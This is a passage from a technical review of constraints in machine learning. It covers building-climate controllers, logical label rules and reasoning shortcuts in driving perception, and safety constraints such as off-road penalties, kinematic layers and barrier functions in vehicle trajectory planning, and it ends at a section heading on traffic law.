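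Jiang and colleagues then retrained both networks on about a month of data with the lamps. On 11 March, which was much warmer than any day in that data, the room's temperature rose above its limit and the agent switched the cooling off. The agent had no constraint like the one on the room model. Training the agent on all the historical data fixed the problem.

Jiang and colleagues did not let an unconstrained model control the office, but they compared models on its records. They trained each design 30 times on each of several amounts of data, from 7 to 300 days. The LSTM was usually slightly more accurate, but its sign violations grew as the training data increased. The networks with hard constraints had no violations. A few LSTMs also passed the check, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to luck with the training settings. They accept that an engineer could use an LSTM for control if it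 passes.

They also list six earlier trials of learned controllers in real buildings:

| What the agent trained on | Trial | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed learned model | Office, 5 months | About 48% energy saving |
| Physics-informed learned model | Office, 22 days | Up to 33% energy saving |
| Simplified thermal equations | Living lab, 2 months | 15% to 50% energy saving |
| EnergyPlus simulation | Office, 11 weeks | About 17% less heating |
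| Modelica simulation | Office, 4 weeks | 14% energy saving |
| No model | Office, 2 months | 4% less electricity |

The learned physics-informed models in the table performed well, which gives good reason to think that learned controllers can save energy in real rooms. But the trials took place in different buildings, seasons and climates and used different baselines, so they provide little evidence of how much a constraint contributes.

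Nguyen and Tique (2024), in *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems*, tested forecasts beyond the training range. Their network outputs a gain for each input, which is the predicted change in temperature per unit change in that input. The forecast is the present temperature plus the sum of each gain multiplied by the latest change in its input. Constraining a gain therefore only requires keeping one of the network's outputs positive.

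The training data came from an empty classroom in Arizona at 68 to 73 °F, and the test data covered 73 to 76 °F. For predictions five steps (25 minutes) ahead, the typical error was 0.73 °F without the constraint and 0.27 °F with it. Adding the constraint as a penalty in the loss worked as well as building it into the network's structure. A more elaborate unconstrained model had an error of 0.42 °F, so part of the gap came from the simplicity of the first unconstrained model. The test had only 100 measurements, which cover a little over eight hours in one room.

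Nguyen and Tique then used the penalised version to control a small laboratory rig with two heaters and two temperature sensors. They had trained the model with heater settings between 10% and 50%, but let the controller go up to 65%. The controller often used the full 65%, and it brought the sensors from 30 °C to their targets of 55 °C and 45 °C in about 200 seconds and held them there. Nguyen and Tique did not run an unconstrained model on the rig.

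Of these closed-loop studies, only Jiang and Dong's compares a constrained model with an unconstrained one, and it does so in simulation. A laboratory rig like Nguyen and Tique's would be a good place to repeat the comparison on real equipment, because a controller that heated the wrong way would not make any occupants uncomfortable. The rig's lower limits on heater power, 30% and 20%, would need to be removed because they would stop an inverted model from switching the heaters off. The training data would also need to change. Nguyen and Tique varied the heaters at random, which would give an unconstrained network a fair chance of learning the right gains. Training both models on records from an ordinary thermostat would be closer to what a building's owner has.

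## Driving: logical rules for what the camera sees

The heating controllers got their temperatures from sensors, but a self-driving car has to identify what is around it from camera images. The network that does this can produce impossible results, such as labeling a traffic light red and green at once.

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2023) wrote rules against such answers for 22 street videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators had already drawn boxes around the road users and traffic lights and given each box labels from a set of 41. Ten labels name the kind of object, such as a pedestrian or a bus; 19 describe its action, which for a traffic light means its colour; and 12 give its location.

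Of the 243 rules, 214 each forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green, from applying to the same box. Two others require every box to have at least one label for what the thing is, and everything except a traffic light to have a location. Most of the other 27 are like the rule that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together the rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

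Giunchiglia and colleagues kept a rule only if every human label in the dataset obeyed it, so they lost some true rules. For example, nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, but some boxes carried both labels by mistake, so they dropped that rule. They also left out rules that people break, such as that pedestrians should cross at crossings. The remaining rules fit these videos but may not fit every country. Giunchiglia and colleagues mention that in some countries a traffic light can show green and amber together.

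Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) report in the preprint of *ROAD-R* that writing the rules took negligible effort compared with annotating the videos. They add that rules can help prevent annotation errors, which is a good reason to write them before annotating.

### What a 90% violation rate means

Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six existing video detectors on this data without the rules. Each one broke at least one rule in more than 90% of its predictions. This figure depends heavily on how a score becomes a label, so it may overstate how often the detectors contradicted themselves.

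A detector gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and predicts the labels that score above a threshold. At a threshold of 0, it predicts every label, which breaks all 214 rules against pairs of labels. At a threshold of 1, it predicts none, which breaks the two rules that require labels. The violation rate is therefore 100% at both thresholds. It rose from just over 90% at a threshold of 0.1 to 99% at 0.9.

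Most predictions broke about two rules, as an empty prediction does. So a large part of the 90% violation rate probably comes from boxes where the detector wasn't confident enough to assign any label. The rate counts both missing labels and contradictions, which are different problems. Real contradictions also occurred, with all six detectors sometimes reporting a light as both red and green.

The more accurate detectors did not follow the rules more closely. A recurrent network called RCGRU, for example, was more accurate than the simplest detector but broke the rules more often.

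### Rules in the loss and after the network

Giunchiglia and colleagues then added the rules to the training loss, using the three fuzzy-logic formulas described earlier, or corrected each prediction afterwards, or did both. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for ranking its correct detections above its mistakes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one well enough. These are the results for RCGRU, which ended up as the best model:

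| Version of RCGRU | Mean average precision | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30.78 | At least 92% |
| Rules in the loss | 31.78 | No significant reduction |
| Rules applied afterwards | 30.78 | None |
| Both | 31.81 | None |

The loss produced almost all of the gain in accuracy, but all of the compliance came from the correction. The loss also improved most of the other detectors, by up to 1.38 points, though a poor choice of formula lowered RCGRU's score by 1.21 points. Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best result over three penalty weights and, for the corrected versions, nine thresholds, which probably makes the constrained versions look slightly better than they are.

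The penalty on violations left the violation rate unchanged, perhaps partly because scores can fully satisfy a fuzzy rule while breaking the real one. In the formula that worked best for RCGRU, the truth of "A or B" is the sum of the two scores, up to a maximum of 1. If all ten labels for what a thing is have a score of 0.1, they add up to 1, which satisfies the rule that a box needs such a label. The penalty is then zero, but none of the labels is above the threshold, so the prediction is still empty.

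The correction step looks for a permitted set of labels close to the predicted one. This search is very hard in the worst case, but a standard solver needed only about a millisecond per prediction. The definition of "close" mattered more. Changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors less accurate, by 0.16 to 0.40 points. If a detector reports both red and green, removing either one counts as a single change, so this method may well remove the correct label. Giunchiglia and colleagues did better by more heavily penalizing changes to labels that the detector usually gets right and is confident about in the case at hand. This never lowered accuracy, but the largest gain was 0.18 points.

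When the detector draws a box around nothing in particular and leaves it unlabeled, the rules also force the correction to add a road-user label. The added label's score is barely above the threshold, so it ranks below the detector's own labels, but a planner that ignored the scores would treat the empty box as a real object.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested the rules on videos from the same collection as the training videos and did not set up a test with unfamiliar streets or weather. The correction would still guarantee compliance with the rules under such a distribution shift, but these results don't show whether the extra point of accuracy would remain.

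Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) hoped to include a variant of ROAD-R in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, but wrote that ROAD-R in its present form does not allow a systematic study of reasoning shortcuts, in which a network follows every rule while misidentifying what the rules refer to.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

In ROAD-R, people labelled everything the rules mention. This is expensive, so engineers often label only the final decision, such as whether the car should stop. They then build a neuro-symbolic predictor, in which a network estimates concepts from the image, such as whether there is a pedestrian, and fixed rules turn those concepts into an action. Training checks only whether the action is right, not the concepts behind it.

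Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the risk with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that swaps the two concepts, reporting a red light when it sees a pedestrian and vice versa, still stops the car whenever it should. So does a network that reports a red light for both. These are reasoning shortcuts, and the accuracy of the actions cannot reveal them.

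Now an engineer puts the same network into an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians:

| Scene | Right action for the ambulance | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Go |

Neither network made a mistake in the ordinary car. Under the ambulance rule, however, both would drive at a pedestrian, and that decision would fully satisfy the rule when applied to the networks' own concepts.

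Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if the car only needs to choose the right action under the original rules. They become a problem when someone relies on the concepts themselves. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, it will report a red light. Similarly, an engineer could prove that the car stops whenever the pedestrian concept is on, but if that concept responds to red lights, the proof doesn't guarantee that the car stops for pedestrians.

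### When the labels cannot settle the concepts

Write $f^*(x)$ for the true concepts in image $x$, $f(x)$ for the concepts that the network reports, and $\beta$ for the rules that turn concepts into an action. Leaving out probabilities, Marconato and colleagues show that the network fits the training distribution perfectly if and only if

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x)) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ that can occur in training.}$$

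This is a weaker requirement than $f(x) = f^*(x)$. If the rules give two different sets of concepts the same action, and one of those sets occurs in training, the network can output the other instead without increasing its training loss. The labels and rules then don't determine the concepts, even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. This result assumes that the network can learn any mapping from images to concepts.

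The stopping rule covers four scenes: a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian, and a red light with a pedestrian. Only a clear road means "go", so the network has to label it correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can label each of them as any of the three and still choose the right action. That gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ ways of labeling the scenes that always produce the right action, but only one labels every scene correctly.

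Training on the ambulance's decisions as well would remove most of these. A lone red light is the only scene where the car stops and the ambulance goes, so the network would have to recognise it. The network could still confuse only the two pedestrian scenes, with and without a red light, which leaves $2 \times 2 = 4$ readings. The three wrong ones give correct decisions under both rules but could cause errors under a third. This needs no concept labels, but someone has to collect examples of emergencies.

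Scenes missing from the training data make the problem worse. If every pedestrian in the training images stood near a red light, the network could ignore pedestrians and still fit the data. It would then fail the first time a pedestrian appeared without a red light, even though the rule hadn't changed.

Bortolotti and colleagues' collection of test tasks, rsbench, includes a program that does this kind of counting before anyone trains a network, though it considers a narrower set of readings. For a rule that requires three concepts to be true together, the program found 6 readings that fit the data when it contained every combination. With a single training example, there were 48 or 336, depending on the example's label. Any count above 1 means that a shortcut exists, so an engineer can decide early whether to change the rules, collect other scenes or pay for concept labels.

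### Real streets, and networks that know what they don't know

A shortcut can exist without training finding it, so researchers have measured what networks learn in practice. BDD-OIA contains 16,082 real dashcam images for training and 4,572 for testing. The task is to decide which of four actions are safe: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The rules connect these actions to 21 concepts, such as green lights and obstacles. The images also have concept labels, which researchers can withhold during training and use afterwards to check what the network learned.

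Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, did this with DeepProbLog, a system that adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an action. Its actions always comply with the rules. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms, was 72% for actions but only 34% for concepts.

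The network also assigned very high confidence to its wrong concepts. The calibration error for the concepts, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 84%. Monitoring the network's confidence would therefore have given no warning of the errors.

BEARS reduces this overconfidence by training several networks one after another, rewarding each for predicting the right actions while identifying concepts differently from the earlier networks. Suppose one network classifies a pedestrian as a red light and another classifies it correctly. Both predict stopping, so their average is still certain about stopping. But the average gives each concept a probability of only 50%, and under the ambulance rule it would be split between stopping and going. An engineer could have the vehicle stop whenever that happens.

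On BDD-OIA, BEARS cut the calibration error from 84% to 58% for all the concepts taken together, and from 75% to 14% for the concepts behind going forward and stopping. BEARS needs no concept labels, but its training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, and Marconato and colleagues used 5 to 10. It also doesn't correct the concepts, so the user learns which ones to distrust but not what is in the image.

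The clearest evidence under a distribution shift comes from a simpler task, adding two handwritten digits. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on some combinations of digits and tested it on others. It got almost none of the new sums right, and its calibration error on them was 92%. BEARS reduced this error to 39%. The answers were still mostly wrong, but the system gave them much lower confidence.

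Identifying uncertain concepts also reduces the number of concept labels needed. In a task about coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues started with 10 labelled examples and requested more where the model was least certain. With BEARS, 50 requests raised concept accuracy above 90%. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when requests were random or based on DeepProbLog's own confidence.

### A few labelled examples

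Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, try to get more out of a small number of labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$. For each concept $c$, it averages these lists over a few labelled examples to get a prototype, $m_c$. A new image then gets its concept according to which prototype is nearest:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\|z - m_c\|^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\|z - m_{c'}\|^2}}$$

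If the squared distance is 1 to the "pedestrian" prototype and 3 to the "no pedestrian" prototype, the probability of a pedestrian is 88%. The rules still influence training, but to classify pedestrians as red lights, the network would have to move their images away from the similar images of labelled pedestrians.

Using one labelled image of each digit as a prototype raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 0.04 to 0.96. Labelling every image of a 4 or 9, without prototypes, took far more work and gave a score of only 0.01. But the prototypes must cover nearly every concept. In a task with coloured shapes, the score was 0.94 when every concept had an example, 0.65 when one had none and 0.42 when two had none.

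Real streets were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images from BDD-OIA, under 1% of the training set. The concept F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but it varied by about 0.15 between runs, so the improvement is uncertain. The network did merge fewer concepts, with a measure of merging that runs from 0 to 1 falling from 0.82 to 0.35, well beyond the variation between runs. First training an ordinary network on the same 126 images improved neither measure. DeepProbLog's starting score of 0.08 is far below the 0.34 in the BEARS experiments, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

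### The ambulance test

BDD-OIA cannot be used to test what happens when the rules change, because researchers cannot produce new dashcam scenes on demand to suit a new rule. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore made SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with the same concepts and actions. They trained five kinds of model under the ordinary traffic rules, then tested them under the rules for ambulances. The table gives F1 scores averaged over ten training runs.

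| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (uses the rules) | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (uses the rules) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck (some concept labels) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Classifier built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Every model got worse under the new rules. The two systems with built-in rules lost 18 and 10 points, far less than the ordinary network's 46. But the best result came from a model without built-in rules, a classifier based on CLIP, which is a network trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. It lost only 9 points. This classifier had no way to take in the new rules, so its high score suggests that many of the right actions were the same for the ambulance as for the car. On this test, broad training on images seems to have helped more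 than built-in rules did.

The concept bottleneck model, which learned from about 700 examples with concept labels, predicted the concepts best but the actions worst. It combines the concepts using a learned weighted sum, which Bortolotti and colleagues think could not express the traffic rules. The obvious next step is to combine concept labels with the exact rules.

### Vision-language models with exact rules

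*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) tests that combination with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In its method, VLC, the model only identifies the concepts in the image, and a small logic program derives the action from them. The paper compares VLC with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to go straight from the image to the answer.

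The SDD-OIA experiment used 6,820 training images and 1,000 shifted ones. The traffic rules stayed the same this time, but the shifted images showed different combinations of permitted actions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did substantially worse on the shifted images than on the normal test. VLC did best on both once its model had learned from the concept labels.

An image counted toward concept accuracy only if the model got all 21 concepts right. The model never did this before training on the labels. Afterwards it did so for 37.33% of the normal test images and 31.92% of the shifted ones. If mistakes were independent, accuracy of about 95% on each concept would produce these figures. The logic program cannot produce a wrong action when all the concepts are right, so VLC's accuracy on actions was at least as high. Another method, Prism, uses a language model to apply the rules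 to the vision-language model's output. It got all four actions right for only 15.64% of the normal images and 17.08% of the shifted ones.

These results required about 143,000 concept labels, 21 for each training image. A program that draws the scenes can generate the labels automatically, but people would have to label images of real streets.

Simpler tasks show more clearly what the rules contribute. In one, the model sees a row of handwritten zeros and ones and has to decide whether the number of ones is odd. Chen and colleagues trained on rows of three digits and tested on longer rows:

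| Method | 3 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| VLC, trained on concept labels | 99.8% | 90.5% | 83.8% |

The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on rows of three digits but no better than chance on longer rows, so it had not learned the rule. VLC always applied the right rule, and its accuracy fell on longer rows only because it misread more digits.

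Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always fail like this. On a task about coloured shapes, a different fine-tuned vision-language model was 95.3% accurate with five shapes and 97.7% with seven, almost as good as VLC. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may learn such rules more reliably.

Exact rules keep a model's reasoning correct when the data shift, but they don't stop it from misrecognizing what is in the image. When Chen and colleagues replaced the shapes with ones the models had not seen in training, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 72.9%. The accuracy of VLC, which had the correct rule built in and a model trained on concept labels, fell from 100% to 80.6%.

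## Driving: safety rules for how the vehicle moves

Once a self-driving car has identified what is around it, one model predicts where other road users will go, and another, the planner, chooses the car's own path. Both usually output positions for the next few seconds. Engineers constrain these paths with four kinds of rule:

| Rule | Usual method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the drivable area | Penalty in the loss | Structure that keeps the path between the road's edges |
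| Respect what a vehicle can physically do | Structural layer that turns controls into a path | Penalty in the loss |
| Keep a safe distance | Penalty or reward in training | Output layer, such as BarrierNet |
| Obey traffic law | Scoring or checking plans at run time | Penalty based on temporal logic |

A planner should almost never leave the road, but a predictor has to allow for other drivers who do. In *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024) likewise note that we expect drivers to obey speed limits but must not rule out speeding. A hard speed-limit constraint would prevent the predictor from ever predicting that a driver will speed.

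### Penalties for leaving the road and for collisions

Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, penalise each predicted position that lies outside the drivable area or too close to its edge. If $\phi_t$ is the distance to the edge at step $t$, counted as negative inside the area, and $m$ is a safety margin, then the loss for one path is

$$\text{off-road loss} = \sum_t \max(0,\; \phi_t + m).$$

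With a margin of 1 metre, a position 3 metres inside the road adds 0 to the off-road loss, one half a metre inside adds 0.5, and one 2 metres outside adds 3. The networks predict six possible paths for each car, because a driver may turn or go straight on. Ordinary training corrects only the path closest to what the driver did, so nothing keeps the other five on the road, whereas the off-road loss applies to all six.

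Collision losses work similarly. *Integration Matters* (2026) measures the area where two vehicles' predicted outlines overlap, which is zero until they touch. A loss based on the distance between the vehicles can take effect before they touch.

Waymo researchers Bansal and Krizhevsky (2018) built *ChauffeurNet*, a planner that learned by imitating human drivers. They found that 30 million examples of good driving were not enough, so they altered the recorded driving to create collisions and drifts off the road, and added losses that penalized both. The resulting model drove a real car. They report that each change mattered, but *Urban Driver* (2021) found that altered examples greatly improved a planner trained only to imitate. Much of ChauffeurNet's improvement may therefore have come from a wider training distribution.

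Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries actions in a simulator and receives a reward. Their reward is zero if the car is at least 1 metre from every other vehicle and at least 1 metre inside the road's edge. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 0.3 metres inside the edge falls short of these distances by 0.6 and 0.7 metres, so its reward is $-0.6 - 0.7 = -1.3$.

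The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely a collision or near miss was. The table shows planners trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Planner | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from records | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
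| Imitation in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination had 38% fewer failures than the best imitator in the hardest scenes, but across all scenes it had slightly more failures and made less progress. The hardest scenes were rare but came from the same city as the training data, so they tested performance on uncommon situations more than on new ones.

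The other vehicles also replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react. Lu and colleagues classified 40 of the combined planner's failures. Fifteen occurred because the planner had departed from the recorded drive and another vehicle ran into it, where a real driver might have braked.

Results in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) suggest that the reward should depend on what happens after the car carries out its plan. A planner trained on a reward for its planned paths succeeded in 78.1% of 180 difficult simulated events, compared with 82.2% for the original released model. When training updated the car's position after each action, the success rate was 95.2%. Even a small offset in a planned path can matter because the car repeats it every time it plans again.

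Engineers can also leave an important rule out of the training signal. The planner in *AXE* (2026) chooses from 8,192 paths using scores for avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area, making progress and resembling human driving. Its labels don't include the state of traffic lights, so the planner can run a red light.

### From controls to a path a car can follow

A network that outputs positions directly can place a car two metres to the side a tenth of a second later. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) prevents this with a kinematic layer. The network outputs controls, such as acceleration and steering, and the layer clips them to permitted ranges and calculates the path step by step. In a simple version, with speed $v$, heading $\theta$, acceleration $a$ and time step $\Delta t$,

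$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta' = \theta + v\,\kappa\,\Delta t, \qquad x' = x + v\cos\theta\,\Delta t, \qquad y' = y + v\sin\theta\,\Delta t.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the curvature of the turn, which is 1 divided by its radius. Training can backpropagate through these formulas, so the network learns which controls produce the recorded path.

Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, found that 89.1% of an ordinary network's predicted paths broke a limit on acceleration or curvature at least once. None did when the network had a kinematic layer. But 28.9% of the recorded paths also broke the limits, which the researchers attribute to noise in the data, so even the best path that obeyed the limits ended an average of 0.59 metres from the recorded endpoint.

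The limits were 8 m/s² for acceleration along the path and 0.3 per metre for curvature $\kappa$, which allows turns as tight as 3.3 metres in radius. A car can make such a turn at parking speed, but at 10 m/s the sideways acceleration would be $v^2\kappa = 30$ m/s², about three times gravity and far beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. An engineer could exclude turns like this by also limiting $v^2\kappa$.

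Abouelazm and colleagues also built the road's edges into the structure. An algorithm takes the left and right edges of each permitted route from a detailed map, and the network chooses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each pair of edge points:

$$\text{path point} = w \cdot \text{left edge} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{right edge}$$

Whatever weight the network chooses, the point lies between the two edges. The kinematic layer then steers the car along these points.

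### Altered roads and unfamiliar cities

This design did very well on recorded scenes with realistic bends added to the road. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) introduced this test in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*. They could make leading models predict paths that left the road in more than 60% of scenes. As *Stay on Track* (2023) explains, the test bends only the road ahead and leaves the car's past movement unchanged. A model that relies heavily on past movement will therefore predict that the car continues straight on.

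Abouelazm and colleagues applied three kinds of bend to the roads in 100 scenes, with 18 variations of each. The ordinary network's off-road rate rose from 1.5% on the original roads to 66%, while the constrained network's rose from 0.17% to 1%. The ordinary network's rates for the three kinds of bend were 29.5%, 51.5% and 61%, so the 66% is probably a worst case across them. The constrained network's remaining errors came from smoothing the road edges. This network was given the edges of the altered road, so the test does not cover driving with an out-of-date map, such as at a new construction site.

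Rahimi and Alahi tried their off-road penalty on the same kind of test. The table gives the off-road loss, which measures how far the predictions strayed.

| Network and data | Original roads: without → with penalty | Altered roads: without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 → 1.58 | 8.89 → 7.41 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 → 0.28 | 4.16 → 1.69 |
| AutoBots, nuScenes | 1.93 → 1.09 | 4.69 → 3.34 |
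| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 → 0.21 | 1.19 → 1.01 |

The penalty reduced the error in all four cases, but in three of them it removed a smaller share on altered roads than on the original ones. In all four, the penalised network strayed more on altered roads than the unpenalised one did on the original roads. The two studies used different networks and measures, but together they suggest that a structural limit works better than a penalty when the map is reliable.

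Abouelazm and colleagues found that physical limits alone did not help with left U-turns, the hardest manoeuvre they tested and one that never appeared in training. The best of six predicted endpoints was wrong by 20.2 metres for the ordinary network and 28.0 metres for a network with only a kinematic layer, which enforces the physical limits. Adding road edges to that layer reduced the error to 3.8 metres. On the ordinary validation data, the constraints slightly reduced accuracy. The error was 1.71 metres for the ordinary network, 2.01 metres with the kinematic layer alone and 1.82 metres with road edges as well.

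Results from unfamiliar cities are less impressive. Schlauch and colleagues first trained a network to recognise which of several hundred candidate paths stay on the road. They then trained it to pick the path that the driver took, with a penalty for moving its weights far from their earlier values. When they trained it on data from Boston and tested it on data from Singapore, where people drive on the left, the endpoint error was 10.95 metres, compared with 11.27 without the road rule. When they trained it on Singapore and tested it on Boston, the rule made almost no difference.

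A simpler network had the same two training stages but no penalty on changing the weights. After training in Singapore, its compliance with the drivable area in Boston was 96%, compared with 90% for a basic network that had not been trained on the rule. However, its endpoint error was also higher, at 14.3 metres compared with 12.8 for the basic network. Many paths stay on the road, so predictions can comply more often and still be less accurate.

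Driving data from other cities can help a planner without any added rule. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) further trained an existing planner on data from three cities and tested it in Singapore. Its average sideways error fell from 8.6 to 5.6 metres, which is still more than the width of a lane.

### Braking before it is too late

A limit on the present control cannot guarantee a safe distance, because a car can obey its acceleration limit until it is too close to stop. A control barrier function addresses this. It is a safety margin $b$ that is zero or more whenever the car is safe, and in the simplest case the controller must satisfy

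$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -p\,b, \qquad p > 0.$$

If $p$ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 30 metres may shrink no faster than 15 m/s, and a margin of 2 metres no faster than 1 m/s. If $p$ is constant, the margin never falls below $b(0)\,e^{-pt}$, so it never reaches zero.

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) adds an output layer that enforces such conditions and the vehicle's limits. In its simplest form, the layer projects the network's control output onto the set of controls that meet these constraints. The network also outputs $p$, which is always positive but can vary with the surroundings.

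Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck at speed $v$ and must stay at least 5 metres away. If the gap is $d$, the margin is $b = d - 5$. Braking by $u$ changes the speed at once but the gap only later, so BarrierNet applies the condition twice. The first application requires $c = p_1 b - v$ to be zero or more. The second requires $dc/dt \ge -p_2\,c$, which gives

$$u \ge p_1 v - p_2\,(p_1 b - v).$$

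At 10 m/s and 35 metres from the truck, $b$ is 30. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.5$, the car must brake by at least $5 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ m/s². If the network proposes 1 m/s², the layer raises it to 2.5, but it leaves a proposal of 4 unchanged. A car that always brakes by the minimum slows down smoothly:

| Time (s) | Margin (m) | Speed (m/s) | Minimum braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
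| 2 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

$p_2$ affects how early the car brakes. At the start, $p_2 = 0.2$ would require braking at 4 m/s², while $p_2 = 1$ would require no braking yet. Xiao and colleagues let the network learn these values because fixed ones often keep vehicles much further from obstacles than necessary.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the vehicle's motion is correct, the vehicle starts in a safe state, and its brakes can deliver the deceleration the formula requires. At 20 m/s with a margin of 44 metres, the formula requires braking at 9 m/s² when both parameters are 0.5. A car limited to 8 m/s² cannot satisfy it, even though it could stop within 25 metres. Raising $p_2$ to 1 lowers the required braking to 8 m/s², which the car can achieve.

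Large values can create the opposite problem by letting the car brake too late. If $p_1$ is 2 and $p_2$ is very large, a car at 10 m/s can wait until its margin is about 5 metres, and must then brake at 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. An unfamiliar scene could lead the network to choose such values, so the engineer should cap them and check that the car can always brake as hard as the layer requires. For wet roads, the check has to use the weaker braking available there. The layer also cannot react to a truck that the cameras have missed.

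Researchers now train such layers for much larger problems. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) reports that the safety margins stayed positive in simulated runs of its trained controllers.

### Training with rules and checking them at run time

The training rewards above improve the planner's proposals but guarantee nothing. A run-time check can reject or correct a proposal in any scene, but may leave the car with a poor alternative. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) tested lane changes at 80 to 90 km/h. With a fixed safety filter, the car strayed more than 3 metres from its intended path and failed to complete the lane change. With a differentiable layer but no joint training, it completed the lane change with a maximum error of 1.9 metres. Training the controller and the layer together improved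 the results further. No version has a strict guarantee, partly because the layer relies on a simplified model of the car.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, compare learned and rule-based planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving, and interPlan, which alters nuPlan scenes. interPlan's scenes include jaywalking pedestrians, accident sites and construction zones (*World Models as Adversaries*, 2026). Scores run from 0 to 100.

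| Planner | Ordinary nuPlan scenes | Hard nuPlan scenes | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD (learned) | 78.4 | 70.8 | 40 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| RAD (rules, more manoeuvres) | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| RAD-LAD (both) | 92.4 | 81.4 | 74 |

Adding RAD, a rule-based planner, to LAD, a learned planner, raised LAD's interPlan score by 34 points. But RAD scored 72 on its own, so LAD contributed only 2 points to the combination. RAD beat PDM-Closed because it can change lanes and look for a new route at every step, not because it enforces stricter rules. This gives it better plans to choose from when something blocks the road.

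More data and larger models have not closed this gap. According to *SAH-Drive* (2025), a scaled-up planner called STR2 reached the top score on ordinary nuPlan scenes but was only slightly better than PDM-Closed on interPlan, because nuPlan contains few rare scenes to learn from.

These scores may overstate how well the rule-based planners drive. PDM-Closed and RAD score candidate plans with a formula designed to match nuPlan's own scoring formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the simulator's simple traffic with vehicles that behave more realistically, and found that the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over.

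Training on particular rules can greatly improve compliance, but the car may still fail to complete the drive. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a planner trained on traffic-sign rules obeyed the sign in 96.6% of simulated drives, but both obeyed the sign and completed the drive in only 71.9%. For one sign, compliance was 100%, but 37.5% of the drives ended in a collision and 28.5% ended off the road. Reference planners with direct access to the rules had the same problem, so most of the failures came from errors in following the route rather than in interpreting the signs.

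### Traffic law as a formula

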